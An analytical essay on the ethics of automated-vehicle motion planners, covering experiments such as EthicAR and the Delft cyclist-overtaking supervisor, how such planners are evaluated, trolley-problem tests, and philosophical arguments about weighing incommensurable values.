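Li and Okhrin built the three principles into a driving agent called EthicAR. They trained it in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on 1,300 scenes that the automated-driving company Waymo recorded in American cities, and tested it on 75 other scenes. The agent picks a target speed, a position across the road and a time in which to reach them, rather than scoring a pool of trajectories. A separate program turns its choices into a smooth path.

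During training, the agent collected rewards for speed, progress and arrival, and had to keep its expected total cost below a limit. In the ethical version, the cost was the weighted sum of the three principles, and in the selfish version it was the automated vehicle's own risk. A standard version with no cost served as a baseline. Because nearly all moments in ordinary traffic carry almost no cost, Li and Okhrin stored the agent's past experience and trained it more often on the moments it had predicted worst.

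| Version | Cost limit | Average risk to automated vehicle | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

At every limit, the ethical version put less risk on others than the selfish one. But the selfish version achieved most of the improvement over the standard version, because a vehicle that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects the people it would have collided with. With a limit of 0.6, the selfish version lowered the risk to others by 0.299 compared with the standard version, and the ethical version by 0.327.

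With the two tighter limits, the ethical version even had a lower risk to itself than the selfish version. Li and Okhrin take this as a sign that cooperative driving benefits the vehicle too, but the way the limits work could also explain it. The selfish version can't have minimised its own risk, since it could have driven exactly as the ethical one did. Training only required it to stay below the limit. The ethical cost also includes other people's risks and the greatest harm to anyone, so the same driving will often produce a higher cost in the ethical version. A limit of 0.6 is then stricter for that version, and the extra caution it requires could lower everyone's risk.

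The figures for the selfish version also suggest how much results vary between trained agents. When the limit tightened from 1.0 to 0.75, the selfish version's risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157, although a tighter limit should lower the risk and Li and Okhrin describe a fall in both versions. This unexplained rise of 0.038 is larger than the gap between the ethical and selfish versions at two of the three limits.

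Li and Okhrin also trained three simpler agents in both versions. One lacked the selective relearning, another had no memory of earlier moments, and the third subtracted the cost from its reward instead of keeping it below a limit. Together with the full agent, they allow ten comparisons between an ethical and a selfish version. The ethical version put less risk on others in five of them and more in the other five. Li and Okhrin blame ineffective training, which is plausible because the simpler agents failed to keep their costs within the limit. The ethical version of the agent without memory, trained with a limit of 0.6, put a risk of 0.213 on others, over twice as much as the selfish version of the full agent. The quality of the training mattered at least as much as whose risk the cost included.

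The baselines also contained moral judgements. Even in the selfish and standard versions, the reward subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. In the running example, VERGE would certainly lose 15 points, while BRAKE would lose an average of 0.75 for its 5 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist. The reward therefore strongly favours BRAKE, the worst option for the cyclist, before any ethical cost is added.

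Li and Okhrin also describe four scenes in detail. In one, the vehicle follows a cyclist while queueing traffic fills the opposite lane. The standard agent and two simpler agents start to overtake and pass uncomfortably close, but EthicAR stays behind. In another, a car turns right into the vehicle's path. EthicAR gives way although it has priority, while the standard agent and one of the simpler agents collide with the car. These scenes give a better sense of the driving than the averages do, but they compare EthicAR's ethical version with the baselines, not with its own selfish version, so they don't show whether it drove cautiously because of its concern for others.

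### When to overtake a cyclist

Staying behind a cyclist can be inconsiderate to both the cyclist and the driver. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor program from Delft University of Technology that monitors a planner and makes it plan again when its driving no longer suits the people involved. The program gives the cyclist, the driver and a policymaker each a score between 0 and 1. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if the car stays there for more than 5 seconds. The driver's score falls after 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. The policymaker's score falls as the car moves into the oncoming lane.

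After t seconds of close following, the driver's score is e^(−0.2(t − 10)) once t exceeds 10, so it drops below 0.7 after about 11.8 seconds. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner searches for a new path and can then apply a smaller penalty for entering the oncoming lane.

Suryana and colleagues tested this in one scenario with a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed into the oncoming lane, overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds, and all three scores returned to 1.

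The car with the supervisor saved 17 seconds because it was allowed to cross the line. The planner normally treats the oncoming lane much like an obstacle, so the car without the supervisor had no realistic chance to overtake. The experiment shows that the trigger works, but hardly tests whether overtaking was right. None of the three scores represents an oncoming driver, who would have the most to lose.

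The thresholds also conflict with each other. If the cyclist's safety score falls at the same rate of 0.2 per metre, it stays above 0.7 only while the car is at least about 6.2 metres away, a distance the car can't keep when overtaking on a narrow road. At a gap of 1.5 metres, the score would be about 0.27. Whether the car overtakes or stays behind, somebody's score must fall below the threshold. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger doesn't resolve such conflicts and leave the choice between alternatives to future work, so for now that choice depends on the planner's own costs.

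The Delft car overtook and EthicAR stayed behind, and the researchers present each as the more ethical behaviour. The two judgements are compatible because traffic filled the oncoming lane in EthicAR's scene. How often a vehicle waits behind cyclists would therefore be a poor measure of its ethics.

### Five ethical settings in the same collisions

To compare moral theories, researchers have to keep the emergency the same and change only the principle. *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, did this with five settings. The settings come from *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020), which ranked eight concerns differently for each theory. The top concern is harming as few people as possible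 in the utilitarian ranking, not harming people outside the vehicle in the altruist and Kantian rankings, and not harming passengers in the egoist ranking.

In the simulation, a car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) can keep its course, turn left or turn right. The program treats the result of each manoeuvre as certain.

| Situation | Utilitarian and egoist | Distributive justice, Kantian and altruist |
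|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead, free lane on the left | Takes the free lane | Takes the free lane |
| Pedestrian ahead, another on the right, oncoming lorry on the left | Hits one pedestrian | Hits the oncoming lorry |
| One passenger, two pedestrians ahead, parked car on the right | Hits the parked car | Hits the parked car |
| Two passengers, one pedestrian ahead, parked car on the right | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the parked car |

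The five settings produced only two patterns of behaviour. Millan Blanquel attributes this mainly to the small number of manoeuvres, but the decision rules also contribute. The utilitarian setting compares the number of passengers with the number of people outside and protects the larger group. The egoist setting protects the passengers, unless a legal requirement overrides it because more people outside would suffer. The two settings can therefore hardly differ unless the groups are the same size.

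The names of the settings are also misleading. The published ranking for distributive justice puts the least damage to any individual first. In the simulation logs, however, the score is the number of people involved plus a severity figure below 1, such as 2.372 for two people. This score therefore ranks outcomes by the number of people, the main concern in the utilitarian ranking, and uses severity only to break ties.

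The utilitarian setting counts how many people would be hurt, but not how badly. In the last situation, it hits a pedestrian to spare two passengers a collision with a parked car. A planner that minimised total harm, using the formula described earlier, would hit the car instead. With the coefficients Li and Okhrin publish, hitting an empty parked car of equal mass at 14 metres per second gives each passenger a Δv of 7 and a harm of about 0.04, or 0.08 for both. A pedestrian weighing 75 kilograms would have a Δv of about 13 and a harm of 0.11, even before allowing for their lack of protection.

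The severity figures are also a problem. Millan Blanquel took them from American statistics on deaths by type of crash, so a common type gets a high figure even if crashes of that type are rarely fatal. Her list gives 0.010 for a head-on crash and 0.072 for a rear-end crash, but the log of one run has 0.072 for head-on and 0.027 for rear-end. In that run, the distributive justice setting turned right, away from the lorry. With the figures in the list, it would have turned left into the lorry's path, because the two scores were otherwise identical.

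Millan Blanquel aimed to show that the program follows its ranked concerns and records its reasons. The logs are useful for this because they make it possible to find the problems described above. But the experiment mainly compares five pieces of code named after moral theories, rather than the theories themselves.

### Traffic that reacts

The other traffic in the Munich test didn't react to the automated vehicle, so Geisslinger and colleagues left out the responsibility term. Li and Okhrin don't say whether the other vehicles in their simulation respond to the automated one. Their forecasts for pedestrians and cyclists use recorded paths, which suggests that those road users don't react. If the vehicles also replayed recorded movements, the benefits that Li and Okhrin attribute to interaction can't have come from other road users responding to considerate driving.

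Replaying other road users along fixed paths can make a planner look more dangerous or safer than it is. If the automated vehicle brakes for a cyclist where the recorded driver did not, a replayed car behind it keeps going and hits it. The test counts this collision against the cautious planner, although an attentive driver in the car behind would have avoided it. A replayed cyclist never wobbles or falls when a car swerves past too closely, so the swerve looks harmless in the test.

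In the running example, the choice of maneuver can depend on how the oncoming driver reacts. If the driver brakes and avoids half of the possible collisions with the automated vehicle, the total risk under CROSS falls from 0.090 to 0.060, still above the 0.050 for BRAKE. If the driver avoids more than two-thirds of them, CROSS has the lowest total and the Bayes principle switches to it. The vehicle would then enter the oncoming lane because its risk calculation assumes that the other driver will usually avoid a collision.

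Simulating drivers who react to the planner therefore raises a moral problem as well as a technical one. If simulated drivers always give way, a planner that pushes in will look safe and efficient. Researchers should test each planner with attentive, slow and distracted drivers, and check whether its good results depend on others giving way. They should also record who had to brake hard, since a manoeuvre can avoid a collision only because another driver made all the effort to prevent it.

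Németh (2023), in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, makes a related criticism of models in which a vehicle picks one of a few fixed routes, each with a known result, because they leave out how pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles respond. He adds that several automated vehicles could greatly reduce the cost of the best solution by coordinating their movements. In the running example, an automated oncoming car that received a warning could slow down or move aside before the first vehicle crossed the line.

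Automated vehicles can also fail to coordinate. If each of two vehicles predicts that the other will brake, both may keep going, even though either plan would have worked with a cautious driver. A test with one ethical vehicle among ordinary cars can't reveal this problem. Millan Blanquel acknowledges the gap and suggests simulating several vehicles with different ethical settings.

### Measuring harm independently

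Most of these tests score a planner at least partly by the numbers it was built to improve. The Munich risk comparison and the EthicAR averages use the same risk estimates as the planner's cost function, and the Delft experiment uses the scores that trigger its new plans. A planner can still fail to reach its own target, as the simpler agents did, so the results are not true by definition. But an error in the harm model will affect the planner and the evaluation in the same way. If the model underestimates the harm to an elderly pedestrian, for example, the planner will expose that person to too much risk, and the evaluation will not detect this.

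Li and Okhrin include a check that is partly independent of the harm formula. They looked for moments when the time to collision with another vehicle, assuming both kept their present speed and path, was under 2 seconds and the risk to others was above 0.25. The ethical version had only three isolated cases, and the standard version had the most. The risk value in this check still comes from the trained risk estimate, but the time to collision doesn't.

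Time to collision has its own limitation, since it doesn't account for how closely a vehicle passes. When the standard agent steered out to pass the cyclist, its path no longer led into the cyclist, so the time to collision became infinite even though the vehicle was about to pass much too close.

A better evaluation would use several measures that the planner itself doesn't use. Researchers could count collisions, record impact speeds, and estimate injuries with a different model from the planner's, such as the severity limits of Evans and colleagues. They could also record the smallest gap to each pedestrian or cyclist and the hardest braking forced on any other road user. If a planner did better than its rival on all of these measures, an error in one harm curve would be unlikely to explain the result.

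### Different weights and rare events

None of these studies varied the weights on the moral principles. Geisslinger and colleagues left the final values to social consensus. Li and Okhrin varied only the cost limit. Suryana and colleagues used a single threshold of 0.7 and noted that a lower one would delay new plans and a higher one would trigger them too often.

Millan Blanquel also tried calculating severity by multiplying two components instead of adding them, and found that the utilitarian setting behaved the same in every situation. Only one of the four situations could have shown a difference, though, because that setting uses the severity score only when the people outside outnumber the passengers.

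A sensitivity analysis changes the settings systematically and records when the result changes. In the running example, suppose the weights on the Bayes, equality and maximin principles can each take any value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and must add up to 1, which gives 66 combinations. The table shows how many combinations lead to each trajectory, for two values of the exponent γ in the maximin term.

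| γ | BRAKE | CROSS | VERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 48 |
| 10 | 5 | 51 | 10 |

The vehicle leaves the road under almost three-quarters of the combinations when γ is 1, and crosses into the oncoming lane under slightly more than three-quarters when γ is 10. Someone who ran only one combination would learn very little about what the planner does at nearby settings. Running four values of γ with all 66 combinations in 2,000 scenarios would take 528,000 runs, which is feasible because each run is short and independent of the others. The researchers could then report over what range of weights cyclists are better off, and how much worse off passengers are as a result.

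Testing more weight settings helps little if each comparison depends on a handful of crashes. Suppose one planner seriously injures a cyclist in 2 of every 1,000 scenarios and another in only 1. Over 2,000 scenarios, they will injure an average of four and two cyclists respectively. If the injuries occur independently, there is a 27 per cent chance that the more dangerous planner will injure no more cyclists than the safer one. With 20,000 scenarios, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

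Researchers can learn more from the same computing time by running every planner in identical scenarios and comparing the results case by case. The hundred highest risks for each Munich planner can't be compared this way because they may come from different scenarios. Researchers can also include many more dangerous situations than real traffic contains, then weight each by how often it occurs on the road. Without the weighting, the total depends on the mix of scenarios, and a planner that does well in handwritten emergencies might look better overall than one that prevents more injuries in everyday traffic.

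### From simulation to the road

Simulation can't show whether a planner copes with a real camera that misses a cyclist, or whether real drivers react as the model predicts. In the 2023 press release *Autonomous driving*, the Technical University of Munich announced that it would test its planner, until then validated only in simulation, in street traffic with the research vehicle EDGAR. Millan Blanquel also lists testing with a physical vehicle, in a safe and controlled environment, as a later step. nuTonomy, however, used ranked rules in its production software.

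TUM also promises that in unclear cases the vehicle will always wait until the risk to everyone is acceptable. Waiting works in the press release's example, where the vehicle is behind a bicycle and a lorry is approaching. It can't work in every case, which is why the planner's limit on risk has a fallback. A road trial would mostly test situations where waiting works.

A trial in ordinary driving would still be useful for showing whether the planner can calculate everyone's risk in time with real sensor data, how much room it leaves cyclists, and whether it delays the traffic behind. Researchers could learn almost nothing from it about how the planner distributes serious injuries, because these are so rare. If a vehicle matched Baidu's 68,000 kilometres without a collision, that would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above about one collision per 23,000 kilometres. In the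 United States, roughly one person dies for every 130 million kilometres driven.

Engineers can fill part of this gap by testing a real vehicle with imaginary road users, as in the nuTonomy test of an unavoidable crash. Researchers could repeat the running example on a closed track with an imaginary cyclist and oncoming car, and check whether the vehicle's brakes and steering carry out the trajectory the planner chose.

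Researchers could also run a planner in a human-driven car without letting it control the car, and record what it would have done. This would add many kilometres of real traffic to the tests at no extra risk. But other road users would be reacting to the human's driving, so whenever the planner chose differently, researchers would still need a simulation to estimate what would have happened next.

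## Whether dilemmas are a fair test of a driving policy

Since road trials can't show how a planner distributes serious injuries, many people judge driving policies by imagined emergencies, most of which are based on the trolley problem. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Many people think it is acceptable to divert the trolley but not to push the man. One person dies and five survive in both cases, so the philosophical problem is to explain why people judge them differently.

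The argument for testing vehicles with dilemmas is that a forced choice isolates one moral difference, so the vehicle's choice reveals the priorities in its driving policy. On this view, the same priorities govern ordinary driving, so a policy that handles dilemmas badly is also a bad policy on the road.

### What a forced choice isolates

The diversion and the push isolate a moral difference because the numbers are the same in both, while the means of saving the five changes. A single case rarely isolates one. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) gives an example of the kind of question on the Moral Machine website: should a vehicle kill three grandfathers or four toddlers? Somebody who spares the toddlers may be counting lives, favouring the young, or both. Nyholm reports the philosopher Frances Kamm's complaint that philosophers carefully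 engineered trolley cases to draw out particular distinctions, and that many of the car versions miss them.

In trolley cases, the outcome of each choice is also known in advance. Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that driving is different because designers have to work with probabilities and unknown amounts of harm. Goodall made the same objection that year in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. He proposed that engineers treat the ethics of automated driving as a problem of risk management, which arises in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies.

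The running example shows how much certainty can matter. Suppose someone turns it into a trolley case by treating every possible collision as certain.

| Trajectory | Total risk, with probabilities | Total harm, if every collision is certain |
|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | 0.050 | 1.00 |
| CROSS | 0.090 | 1.60 |
| VERGE | 0.090 | 0.60 |

The Bayes principle selects BRAKE when the outcomes have probabilities and VERGE in the simplified version, where they are certain. The Munich maximin term selects VERGE in both versions. Testing the two principles only on the simplified version would therefore wrongly suggest that they select the same action in this emergency.

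This is a good objection to tests that treat outcomes as certain, but not to forced choices as such, because a test can include probabilities. Krügel and Uhl included them when they asked people to position a car between two other road users, a task they call a continuous trolley problem.

Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Nyholm describes students who ask whether the bystander would go to prison, and teachers who tell them to set the question aside. Questions of responsibility can't be set aside after a real crash. Google accepted part of the responsibility when one of its experimental cars hit a bus in 2016. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company offered her family a settlement. The people in standard trolley cases are also equally innocent, whereas a road user may have created the danger they are in.

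Better cases can fix some of this. Nyholm cites Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, who find that the early trolley papers distinguish between people already involved in a danger and people outside it. In the running example, the oncoming driver is uninvolved until the vehicle crosses the line. A well-matched pair of cases could test how much weight a policy gives to this distinction.

The decisions that led up to the emergency are harder to include. The novelist Dorothy Allison refused to say whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one. She thought the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. For a vehicle, the equivalent question is why it was travelling so fast. A vehicle that can slow by 7 metres per second each second needs about 10.3 metres to stop from 12 metres per second, but only 5.8 metres from 9. A policy that slows the vehicle near cyclists will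 therefore lead to fewer dilemmas, but a test that starts with the cyclist already in front of the vehicle does not measure this benefit.

### What an answer reveals

Very different priorities can produce the same action in a dilemma. In the running example, a planner that follows the Bayes principle brakes, and so does one that counts only the passenger's risk, because braking is also best for the passenger. With γ at 1, 48 of the 66 combinations of weights in the earlier sensitivity analysis lead to VERGE, so a tester who saw the vehicle leave the road could rule out only the other 18. A planner with sound priorities might also choose badly because it underestimates the harm to a cyclist. Testers would need many dilemmas, chosen so that the policies they want to tell apart lead to different actions.

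A company's statements are even weaker evidence, because they don't establish what its software will do. At the Paris motor show in 2016, a Mercedes representative said the company's automated cars would always put their occupants first. After a public outcry, he withdrew the statement and said journalists had taken it out of context.

Some philosophers doubt that vehicles will face these choices. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a vehicle going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice about it. Rebecca Davnall argues that if the brakes work and somebody is within the braking distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving. If she is right, every sensible policy would brake hard because of vehicle dynamics, whatever its moral priorities. But we would still have to decide whose safety counts, since BRAKE is the worst option for the cyclist. Krügel and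 Uhl also deny that a rule such as hitting the brakes can settle how vehicles should divide risk in regular traffic.

Keeling defends trolley cases without claiming that they are likely to happen. Nyholm reports that Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* compares them to the ideal gas law, a simplification that does not describe how every gas behaves. Unrealistic cases can similarly help people work out what matters to them.

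This defence is convincing when the case tests a principle. Leben's rule would endanger nine people for a tiny gain to one. Because Leben offers the rule for collisions in general, that counts against it even if the situation never occurs. The defence is less convincing when the case tests a planner. Physicists know that the gas law goes wrong at high pressures and low temperatures, and they can correct for it. Nobody has a comparable way to predict, from a verdict about certain deaths, how a vehicle that weighs small probabilities will behave.

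### From one choice to a policy

A manufacturer sets a rule in advance for every vehicle it sells, unlike the bystander in the trolley problem, who decides once. Menon and Alexander argue in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that designers, who don't have to decide in the middle of a crash, should achieve measurably better results than a human driver.

A rule set in advance can also deserve a different judgment from a single act that follows it. In 1996, Kamm imagined a driverless ambulance that could be programmed either to always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or to never hit pedestrians to save time. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, the first setting would save ten patients a year and kill two pedestrians. Running over one pedestrian to save one patient looks wrong. Yet the policy lowers each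 resident's yearly risk of death by 8 in 100,000, provided everyone is equally likely to be the patient or the pedestrian. People may still reject the policy, but judging the single act wrong doesn't settle whether the policy is wrong.

The remaining premise, that priorities carry over from emergencies to ordinary driving, is false for some designs. Dietrich and Weisswange propose separate rules. When people are in immediate danger, the vehicle would minimise deaths and treat everyone alike. In other traffic, it would share out safety, comfort and progress fairly, and might give more weight to the needs of an ambulance. The moral profiles of Evans and colleagues also apply only in a dilemma. With either design, even a tester who fully understood the emergency rule could know nothing about the rule the vehicle follows nearly all the time.

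The Munich planner uses the same risk terms throughout, but dilemmas do not test one of its most important everyday settings, the weight given to risk against comfort and progress, because the planner drops that weighting when no valid trajectory remains.

Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction. In an article for The Conversation, he points instead to pedestrian crossings with limited visibility, junctions and left turns. He thinks a city has to balance competing interests and agree on how cars should handle these situations, because the choices affect everyone there. A paper from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, also argues that other design choices matter far more morally than trolley cases.

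### Overtaking a cyclist

Suppose an automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a car approaches in the other lane. The vehicle can pass within its own lane, coming within 0.8 metres of the cyclist (NARROW), move partly into the other lane and leave 1.5 metres (WIDE), or stay behind for 20 seconds until the car has gone (WAIT). The table gives invented figures for the expected number of serious injuries per million such encounters.

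| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARROW | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| WIDE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| WAIT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

WAIT ranks first by casualty count, and NARROW and WIDE tie, although NARROW puts all the risk on the cyclist. Menon and Alexander similarly argue that automated vehicles could reduce total road deaths while moving risk from one class of people to another.

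The casualty count also leaves out delay. Compared with either alternative, WAIT prevents one serious injury per million encounters but delays passengers by a total of 20 million seconds, or about 5,600 hours. The total is higher if people are queueing behind. Someone has to decide whether preventing the injury justifies the delay, because that judgment can't be made from the casualty count alone.

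If a car passes a cyclist at 0.8 metres without contact, the count does not change, even if the cyclist is so frightened that they give up cycling. WAIT can also be unpleasant for the cyclist, because the car stays close behind for 20 seconds. Courtesy covers smaller matters, such as whether the oncoming driver has to slow down because the vehicle chose WIDE. The law may settle part of the question, since some countries require a gap of 1.5 metres, but leaving that gap may mean crossing a line that drivers must not cross.

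A planner's choice also applies to thousands of vehicles. If 10,000 vehicles each overtake ten cyclists a day, they make 36.5 million passes a year, and a difference of one injury per million passes becomes 36 or 37 injured people a year. A casualty count can include this by multiplying the risk per pass by the number of passes. How people adapt is much harder to include. Cyclists may avoid roads where automated vehicles always squeeze past them, and if the vehicles always wait instead, impatient drivers may take more risks to get round them.

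### What experts said about an ordinary case

The Delft group behind the supervisor program also asked specialists about a similar situation. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, whom they found through professional networks and referrals. They give the number of countries as seven, which fits the 35 people they contacted, but the 18 who took part came from only four: the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel.

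In online interviews, the experts first answered open questions about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They then watched a video in which a vehicle carrying a passenger who must be on time for an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The researchers asked the experts what would happen next and why. The researchers coded the transcripts independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

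In answer to the open questions, the experts gave 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality, fairness, comfort, emissions and local custom. In the video case, those who expected the vehicle to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, such as saving time and not frustrating the drivers behind, and several thought the human driver would take over to do it. Experts on both sides cited safety, with one worried about a risky manoeuvre and another about disrupted traffic. Several said the vehicle should overtake despite the line, and only one, the specialist in law, said outright that it should stay behind.

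Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. Where strictly obeying the law would reduce comfort or efficiency or harm the environment, the vehicle should do what is practical, as long as it stays fully safe. Otherwise it should obey the law by default, with carefully limited exceptions.

The interviews are good evidence of which reasons experts consider, but weak evidence of how many hold each view or how much weight they give it. In the question about the video, the interviewers asked for a prediction, so only experts who volunteered an opinion said what the vehicle should do. One expert appears in the results among those who would accept crossing the line, but in the discussion as an advocate of strict rule-following.

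The guidelines also work best when the opposite lane is empty. With a car approaching, as in the invented example, WAIT is safer by one injury in a million, so a rule that always puts safety first would make the vehicle wait no matter how long the delay. One of the experts remarked that a vehicle that put zero risk first might not move at all.

### Agents, deeds and consequences

Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, object that trolley cases leave out the character of the person acting and are unsuitable for low-stakes situations. They propose studying moral judgements with experiments that show people everyday traffic scenes in virtual reality instead. Their design uses the agent-deed-consequence model, a psychological theory which holds that people judge an act by evaluating together the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself,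 and its consequences.

A driver who overtakes a cyclist might be taking an injured child to hospital or showing off to a friend. The driver might respect a solid line or cross it, and the cyclist might be unharmed or fall. Combining these possibilities gives eight scenes. Researchers could compare people's judgements of the scenes to estimate how much the motive, the legality of the manoeuvre and the outcome each count, and whether a good motive makes people more willing to excuse an illegal manoeuvre.

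The model suits human drivers better than planners. A planner has no motive for passing closely, so participants would have to judge the people who programmed it, such as a manufacturer that allowed narrow gaps to advertise shorter journeys. Virtual traffic also puts nobody at risk, and learning how people judge a close pass doesn't show that their judgement is right. But researchers could use the method to compare judgements about emergencies with judgements about everyday driving, which the argument for dilemma tests assumes are linked.

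### How often a disagreement matters

A dilemma can show that two principles conflict. In the running example, following the Munich maximin term instead of the Bayes principle adds 0.040 expected serious injuries each time the dilemma occurs. Even if such emergencies are rare, the vehicle will do something when one occurs, so engineers have a reason to examine the conflict.

The example can't show how often the disagreement matters on the road. If the fleet of 10,000 vehicles meets this emergency five times a year, choosing VERGE instead of BRAKE adds 0.2 expected serious injuries a year, far fewer than the 36 or 37 that depend on the overtaking rule. At 1,000 emergencies a year, the choice adds 40, slightly more than the overtaking rule does. Finding out which frequency is closer to the truth requires counting how often each situation occurs in traffic.

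## Whether moral weighing can be a fixed calculation

It is fairly simple to compare an emergency rule with an overtaking rule by the serious injuries each causes, because both totals have the same unit. A planner has to do more than this. Its cost function also covers delay, discomfort and broken traffic rules, and a weighted sum of such different things rests on four premises:

1. All the considerations fit on one scale.
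2. Each consideration makes a separate contribution, and the contributions add up.
3. Each consideration keeps the same weight from case to case.
4. The vehicle ought to take the option with the best total.

Most of the philosophers who dispute these premises were not thinking of vehicles, but their arguments apply to planners too.

### Whether everything fits on one scale

Every risk in the running example is a chance of serious injury, so the cyclist's risk and the passenger's have a common unit, but injury and delay do not. In the overtaking example, WAIT causes one fewer serious injury per million encounters than WIDE, but it delays each passenger by 20 seconds.

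The philosopher Joseph Raz used what is known as the small-improvement argument to question whether such options always have a ranking. He described someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good.

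The same argument applies to overtaking. Suppose a well-informed person thinks that neither WAIT nor WIDE is better. If they regarded the two as exactly equal, they would think WAIT better once the wait was cut to 19 seconds. If they still think neither is better, they can't have regarded the two as equal. A cost function can't reproduce this pattern because it gives each option a number. Either one number is lower or the two are the same, and if they are the same, any improvement breaks the tie.

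One reply is that either one option is better or the two are equal, and the person doesn't know which. The philosopher John Broome defends another reply, that "better" is vague, like "bald". No exact number of seconds makes WAIT worse than WIDE, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers the appeal to ignorance by comparing coffee and tea. Someone who has tasted both may judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. This person does not seem to lack any relevant knowledge. Chang concludes that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", and that they can remain on a par when one is slightly improved.

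Chang uses a chain of small steps to argue that such options are comparable. In the overtaking case, the chain starts with an hour's wait behind the cyclist, which is clearly worse than WIDE and therefore comparable with it. Shortening the wait by one second surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable. After 3,580 such steps the wait is down to 20 seconds, so WAIT and WIDE should be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one grain from a heap never seems to destroy the heap, yet removing enough of them does. The objection weakens the case for a fourth relation but doesn't affect the example of the coffee and the tea.

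A vehicle moving at 12 metres per second has to follow some trajectory, but having to choose one doesn't show that the options are comparable. A planner that always took the first trajectory it generated would also choose every time, but its choices wouldn't rank the options by value. Chang's claim is likewise about the judgements people would reach setting aside any practical need to choose.

Because the planner has to choose, it does need a rule for options without a ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is justified as long as no other option is better. Chang thinks the options must also be comparable, but she counts options that are on a par as comparable. Under both views, a planner could pick either WAIT or WIDE if the two are on a par.

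Engineers can build this into a planner by giving it a range of weights. Suppose they think a cyclist's risk should count between two and three times as much as anyone else's, and can't narrow it down further. One trajectory then beats another only if its total is lower throughout the range. Each total changes linearly with the weight, so checking both ends of the range is enough.

| Trajectory | Total with a cyclist's weight of 2 | Total with a cyclist's weight of 3 |
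|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| BRAKE with the passenger's risk cut to 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.129 |
| CROSS | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| VERGE | 0.100 | 0.110 |

BRAKE and VERGE both beat CROSS, but neither beats the other. The improved BRAKE beats the original but still doesn't beat VERGE, as in Raz's example. If the planner stored only the lowest and highest total for each trajectory, it couldn't rank the improved BRAKE above the original, because their ranges are almost the same. Chang argues more generally, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that intervals can't represent options that are on a par.

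The planner still has to pick BRAKE or VERGE. If it breaks the tie by comfort, it will probably brake every time, and the cyclists will bear most of the risk in every such emergency across the fleet. The tie-break therefore needs as much justification as the weights.

A planner that replans every 0.1 seconds might also alternate between BRAKE and VERGE and carry out neither. Philosophers have discussed this problem in choices between careers. Someone who may choose either of two unranked careers, music or law, could leave music for a slightly worse legal career, then leave that for a musical career slightly worse than the first. Each switch is permissible, but together they leave the person worse off. Broome thinks that someone who has made such a choice should stick to it unless they are willing to disown it. Similarly, a planner could keep its current trajectory until another is better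 under every weight in the range.

The philosopher Caspar Hare adds chance to the problem. Suppose a 20-second delay and a close pass that frightens the cyclist are on a par, and the results of two manoeuvres depend on what another driver does, with each possibility equally likely.

| Manoeuvre | Other driver gives way | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| X | 19-second delay | Slightly less frightening pass |
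| Y | Frightening pass | 20-second delay |

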